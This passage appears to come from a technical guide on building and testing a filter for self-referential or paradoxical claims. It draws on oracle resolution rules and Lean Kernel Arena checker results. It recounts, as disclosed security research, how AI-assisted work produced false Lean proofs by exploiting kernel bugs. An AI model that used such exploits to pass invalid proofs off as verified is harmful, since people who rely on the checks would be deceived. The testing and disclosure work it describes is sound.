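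Metaculus limits references between questions. Its checklist includes the question "Does the resolution avoid linking/dependence on other Metaculus questions?" Metaculus says links hide complexity and can spread misunderstandings from one question to the next. Keeping questions separate also prevents cycles. Metaculus does allow conditional questions of the form "If X happens, will Y?", but both X and Y must be existing yes-or-no questions. A conditional question therefore can't be its own condition, as the Curry claim is. If the condition turns out false, Metaculus annuls the question, whereas the truth table for "if" would make it true.

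Other services accept nearly any question and deal with bad ones when answering. UMA is an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. When people dispute an answer, holders of UMA's currency settle it by majority vote (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Voters asked "Will this market resolve to No?" would be in the same position as a verifier given the rejection claim, so they would need a third answer.

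UMA's standard format for yes-or-no questions, *UMIP 107*, adds no restrictions on what people may ask, but it allows four answers: no, yes, cannot be determined, and too early to determine. UMA's *Polymarket*, a guide for people who propose answers, gives the example "Was the weather nice on January 6th, 2022?", which voters should answer with "too early" on 5 January and "cannot be determined" on 7 January. The distinction is useful because a question asked too early should be tried again later, while a vague one needs new wording. Reality.eth, another oracle, also offers "invalid" and "answered too soon", and lets people reopen questions that received the second answer.

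UMA's default code for "cannot be determined" is 0.5, halfway between no and yes. It sets how the money is split and shouldn't be read as a probability. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* discusses a market on whether Joe Biden would be "senile" during a debate. Nobody had defined the word, and UMA's voters settled on "unknown/50–50". An intake filter could have sent the question back for a definition before anyone traded. Augur addresses this problem by making market creators post a deposit, which they lose if the market resolves as invalid.

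Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when "reality is clear but the question is not". It doesn't score forecasters in either case. A verifier that gives no answer should also report which of these reasons applies, since more evidence could settle a question whose facts are unclear but not one that is itself unclear.

Operators can also prevent some problems by restricting the form of questions. *The Dodona Protocol* (Caldarelli, 2026) describes an oracle that takes structured questions, which a named expert answers. The answers are binding because the parties agreed in advance to accept them, and Caldarelli doesn't present them as objective truth. A verifier could similarly provide a form with separate boxes for the subject, date and source, leaving less for a language model to interpret.

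One of UMA's formats gives false claims and unresolvable claims the same result, which is the mistake a verifier most needs to avoid. The format was designed for assertions about the world and allows only two results. The rule for the second is "Return the 0 value if the claim is false or cannot be resolved." In December 2025 UMA replaced this format with another that has the same specifications, according to UMA's *ASSERT_TRUTH Deprecation*. If one person asserts that the weather was nice and another asserts that it wasn't, and voters can resolve neither claim, both get 0. This is reasonable if 0 means only that nobody established the claim. But a program that treats 0 as "false" will mark both claims false, even though one is the negation of the other.

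### "The filter will reject this claim"

A claim can also be about the filter. Let F be "The filter will reject this claim", where "reject" means not passing the claim to the verifier.

| What happens to F | Truth of F | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects it and reports "not checked" | True | None |
| The filter rejects it and reports "false" | True | The system has called a true claim false |
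| The filter admits it, and the verifier reads the filter's log and returns "false" | False | None |
| The filter declines it or sends it back | False | None |

If the filter rejects F, then F is true. This causes no contradiction, because rejecting a claim is different from judging it false. The system leaves a true claim unchecked, as every sound filter for a rich language sometimes must. It makes an error only if it reports the rejected claim as false.

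Admitting F is the most informative choice. The filter has already logged its decision when the verifier sees F, so F is now as easy to check as the version claim. The filter must not check whether F is true before deciding, because it would have to predict its own decision.

Some combinations are harder, such as "Either the filter will reject this claim or the verifier will return 'false' on it." If the filter admits this claim, the first half is false, and the verifier is left with the second half, a rejection claim, which it has to decline. If the filter declines the claim at once, both halves are false and neither component has made an error. A filter that can't analyse such combinations can safely decline every claim about its own pending decision, though this also excludes a few easy ones like F.

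People use "reject" both for refusing to check a claim and for finding it false, so the two are easy to confuse. A system should therefore store the filter's outcome and the verifier's verdict in separate fields, and leave the verdict empty for any claim that the filter didn't admit. Programs that read the results need to handle the empty field explicitly, since some programming languages treat an empty value as "false" in a yes-or-no test. Users should see "We did not check this claim", followed by the reason.

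## Testing a filter for both kinds of error

Whoever runs the intake procedure has to test how often the filter admits harmful claims and how often it refuses harmless ones. The test has to count these errors separately, because a filter can avoid the first completely by refusing everything and the second by admitting everything.

### Two error rates

In this example with invented numbers, a service receives 10,000 claims, of which 20 are paradoxical, 300 are harmless self-descriptions like the word-count claim, and 9,680 don't refer to themselves. A filter that searches for phrases such as "this sentence" blocks 12 of the paradoxes and 240 of the self-descriptions. A filter that draws the dependency graph blocks all 20 paradoxes but also 30 self-descriptions, because it sometimes misclassifies a remark about wording as a remark about truth.

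| | No filter | Phrase filter | Structural filter | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradoxes admitted, of 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless claims refused, of 9,980 | 0 | 240 | 30 | 9,980 |
| Total refusals | 0 | 252 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Share of refusals that are right | – | 4.8% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The phrase filter refuses only 2.4 percent of harmless claims, but fewer than one in twenty of its refusals are correct, compared with two in five of the structural filter's. Harmless claims outnumber paradoxes by about 500 to one, so the phrase filter wrongly refuses about 12 harmless claims for every paradox in the input.

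Overall accuracy is a bad measure here because, as the last row shows, the service would score best with no filter at all. The figure of 2.4 percent is also misleading, because those 240 refusals make up 80 percent of the self-descriptions. A test report should therefore give the refusal rate for self-descriptions separately.

The share of refusals that are correct depends on the mix of claims, and test sets usually contain far more paradoxes than real traffic does. On 300 paradoxes and 300 self-descriptions, a phrase filter with the same error rates would stop 180 paradoxes and refuse 240 harmless claims, so 43 percent of its refusals would be correct instead of 5 percent. The two error rates stay the same when the mix changes, provided the claims of each type are similar. A tester can therefore measure them on a balanced set and use them to calculate the share of correct refusals for the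 service's own traffic.

A perfect score on 20 paradoxes is also weak evidence. A filter that misses 14 percent of all paradoxes would still stop 20 randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the tester needs a filter to stop about 300 paradoxes without a miss. Both figures assume that the paradoxes are chosen at random, which isn't how people trying to get a claim past a filter choose them.

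### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that tests proof checkers and counts both kinds of error. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks finished proofs, and other programmers have written their own kernels for the language. The site runs these programs on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, announced it on 19 January 2026.

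Some tests concern self-reference. A checker has to accept the usual definition of the natural numbers, even though it defines the type in terms of itself (a number is either zero or the successor of another number), but it has to reject a type that violates strict positivity.

The Arena also has dummy programs for testing its own scoring. One of them, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"*, rejects every proof it receives. In a snapshot from early 2026, it scored 42 out of 42 on soundness because it rejected every invalid proof, and 0 out of 94 on completeness because it also rejected every valid one. A claim filter that refused everything would likewise get a perfect score on a test that contained only paradoxes.

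By late November 2026 the set had grown to 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 without an expected answer, and the site listed 36 checkers. Of these, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and 12 of the 27 also accepted every valid one. A few of the results:

| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected, accepted, declined | Valid proofs: accepted, rejected, declined |
|---|---|---|
| official, Lean's own kernel | 97, 0, 0 | 150, 0, 0 |
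| nanoda | 97, 0, 0 | 148, 0, 2 |
| lean4lean | 97, 0, 0 | 143, 7, 0 |
| mini | 76, 0, 21 | 105, 0, 45 |
| lean4cobol | 94, 0, 3 | 122, 21, 7 |
| tenet-jvm | 96, 1, 0 | 149, 1, 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | 84, 2, 11 | 116, 1, 33 |

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject. It therefore puts lean4cobol, which rejected 21 valid proofs, above tenet-jvm, which made two mistakes in total. This order is better suited to a verifier that uses accepted claims as premises than to one that checks each claim in isolation.

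Several of the Arena's tests have a near-copy, with a name ending in "-bad", for which a checker should give the opposite result. Both of tenet-jvm's mistakes came from one such pair, which involves base-2 logarithms. Tenet-jvm rejected the valid proof and accepted the invalid one.

### Declined and unsettled cases

A checker may also decline a test, for instance because it doesn't support a feature the proof uses. The Arena excludes declined tests from both correctness scores, and it treats crashes and timeouts as declined. The dummy checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"* declined all 151 tests in a later snapshot, so both of its correctness scores were 0 out of 0.

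Declining is reasonable for a program like mini, Breitner's simple kernel, which covers only part of Lean. But a program can also avoid errors by declining difficult cases, so a test report should list the number declined alongside the counts of both kinds of error. A program that declines some cases can still be wrong about the rest. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs.

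The scoring only works if a program signals a rejection differently from a failure. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena's connection to nanoda reports other failures as rejections. If nanoda failed while checking an invalid proof, the failure could therefore be scored as a correct rejection. A test of a claim filter should likewise record a crash on the liar sentence separately from a rejection, because a filter that crashes hasn't detected the paradox.

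Thirty of the tests have no expected answer because people disagree about what a correct checker should do. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the specification for outside checkers included every quirk of the official kernel. In an early case, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements weren't propositions. Breitner considered this borderline because nobody could use it to prove a falsehood, and nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, added the missing check.

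It is also unclear whether a claim filter should exclude the truth-teller, "This sentence is true." Datalog's convention makes it false, while a search for consistent truth values finds that it could be either true or false. A tester should settle such cases in the filter's written rules before the test and exclude any unsettled ones from the scores.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

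The official kernel's perfect score in November includes tests that developers wrote after it had failed. The best-known failure involved the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. It exploited a gap in the kernel's check on nested self-referring types, which refer to themselves inside another type. A harmless example is a tree in which each branching point holds a list of smaller trees.

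To check such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, in effect a version of "list" for trees. Lean's developers explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. If the definition passes along an argument that the list's contents never use, the argument disappears from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Somebody could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove falsehood. By the principle of explosion, they could then prove anything, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

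The part of Lean that reads users' text would have caught the bad expression, but a program can send definitions to the kernel directly. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, didn't prevent the attack either.

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda examined the argument that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a value, nanoda didn't check the type's name. The disproof contained such an expression inside the skipped argument. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its developers had fixed it about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

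On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. They also advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda.

Lean's kernel failed in one place to apply the logic's rule that every argument must have the right type. The bug didn't reveal a contradiction in the logic itself. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. A claim filter can also fail to implement its rules correctly. A theorem guarantees that finite stratified batches contain no paradox, but the filter's code can still miss references between claims, as the early SHACL query did.

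#### The stricter rule and its cost

The July fix made the kernel check the type of the forgotten argument. Arthur Adjedj soon pointed out a case the fix missed, where the argument has the right type but is the wrong one. This can happen when a type E has a parameter w and its definition mentions E inside another type, with a fixed value in place of w. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, rejects every definition of this form. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, such mismatches could otherwise go undetected in places the kernel's checks didn't reach.

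Lean Kernel Arena gained a test for each case. *Test "nested-unused-param"* comes from the false disproof, and checkers should reject it. In late November, 31 of the 36 checkers did, four gave no verdict, and one accepted it. *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains an example of Adjedj's case. Nobody knows how to prove a falsehood from this particular definition, so the test doesn't count towards either score. In late November, 17 checkers accepted it, 17 rejected it, and two declined. The stricter rule may therefore reject some harmless definitions.

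#### What independent checkers caught

The release of 21 August also fixed other kernel faults, including one caused by stored results. If the kernel had found that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal, even though comparing them directly would have failed. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons came before it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault, using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to produce two false proofs, both of which Nanoda rejected.

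Nanoda and the official kernel both accepted a false proof that exploited a different bug, in how the kernel decided whether something was a proposition. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug. An up-to-date nanoda did not have the July bug, but lean4lean did, because its handling of self-referring types is translated from the official kernel's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns for this reason that the program is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean is still useful because people can prove theorems about its code, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already uncovered one soundness bug.

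Independent checkers also can't catch faults outside the part they duplicate. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. Breitner deliberately limited the Arena to testing kernels. A claim filter also depends on surrounding code, such as the code that splits a document into claims and the code that stores the verdicts, so at least some tests should run through the whole system.

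### A test plan

The core of the test set should be matched pairs, each with a harmless claim and a harmful one that differ as little as possible. Bae's twins served a similar purpose for language models.

| Should pass | Should not pass as written | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence has eight words or is false" | "This sentence has nine words or is false" | Whether the filter relies on phrases |
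| Claim 40: "Claim 41 is true." Claim 41: "Claim 42 is true." Claim 42: "Claim 39 is false." | The same, but with claim 42 reading "Claim 40 is false" | Indirect self-reference |
| The three-claim cycle | The same cycle, but with C reading "A is true and B is true" | Solvable cycles |
| "The verifier rejected claim 4071 yesterday" | "The verifier will reject this claim" | Past and pending verdicts |
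| "Acme hid a leak, and Acme will deny it" | "Acme hid a leak, and anyone who denies it is part of the cover-up" | Clauses about dissent |

Both sentences in the first row have eight words. The left one is true because its first half is true. The right one has a false first half, so only "is false" remains, which makes it a liar sentence. In the second row, claim 39 is "2 + 2 = 5", so all three claims on the left are true, while those on the right form a paradox.

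The tester should count a pair as passed only if the filter handles both halves correctly. A filter that refuses every claim in the table gets half of the entries right but passes no pairs. The tester should also specify the exact outcome expected for each claim. The filter should decline the rejection claim, for example, so if it reports "no consistent value" there, it has given the wrong reason. If a service deliberately bans all cycles, the tester should still count its refusal of the three-claim cycle as a harmless claim refused, so that the operator can see how many harmless claims the ban excludes.

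A program can produce many more tests for the structural step. It generates random batches of up to ten claims, tries every assignment of truth values, and records whether each batch has no solution, one solution or several. The tester can then check whether the filter does worse on longer chains or on cycles with exactly one solution. Because the program words its claims in a fixed way, these batches don't test how well the filter recognizes references in varied wording. To test that, people have to write claims that refer to one another by quotation, row number, location or a remark such as "Most of your answers today were wrong".

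Lean's August bug suggests also testing the filter by submitting the same batch in several different orders. If the outcomes differ, the filter is probably reusing stored results that it shouldn't.

#### A second implementation

Somebody who hasn't seen the filter's code should write a second version from its written rules. The tester then runs both versions on the same claims and investigates every disagreement. According to Lean (2026), the reason for having several kernels is likewise that their disagreements expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

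The benefit depends on how independent the versions are. Suppose each admits 5 percent of paradoxes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 percent of paradoxes get past both, but if one version is a translation of the other, the figure may stay close to 5 percent. Requiring both to admit a claim also increases wrong refusals. If each refuses 1 percent of harmless claims, together they may refuse up to 2 percent. An attacker can also search for a claim that exploits a different bug in each version, as the false disproof did, so the operator has to keep both up to date.

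#### Reviewing refusals and admissions

The filter should log each refusal with the original text, the step that refused it, the reason, the dependency graph and the filter's version. In the invented example, a reviewer could read all 50 of the structural filter's refusals and find the 30 mistakes. Complaints alone would reveal fewer, because many users will reword a refused claim or give up.

A log of refusals omits the paradoxes that the filter admitted. The phrase filter in the example admitted 9,748 claims, including eight paradoxes, so a random sample of 100 admitted claims has only about an 8 percent chance of containing a paradox. Reviewers will find more by reading the admitted claims that mention truth, verdicts or other claims, and those on which the verifier timed out or contradicted itself.

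Each confirmed mistake should become a permanent test, paired with a test of a nearly identical claim that calls for the opposite decision. Without the second test, a programmer might respond to a paradox the filter let through by banning its wording, and no test would show that the filter had begun to reject harmless claims with the same wording.
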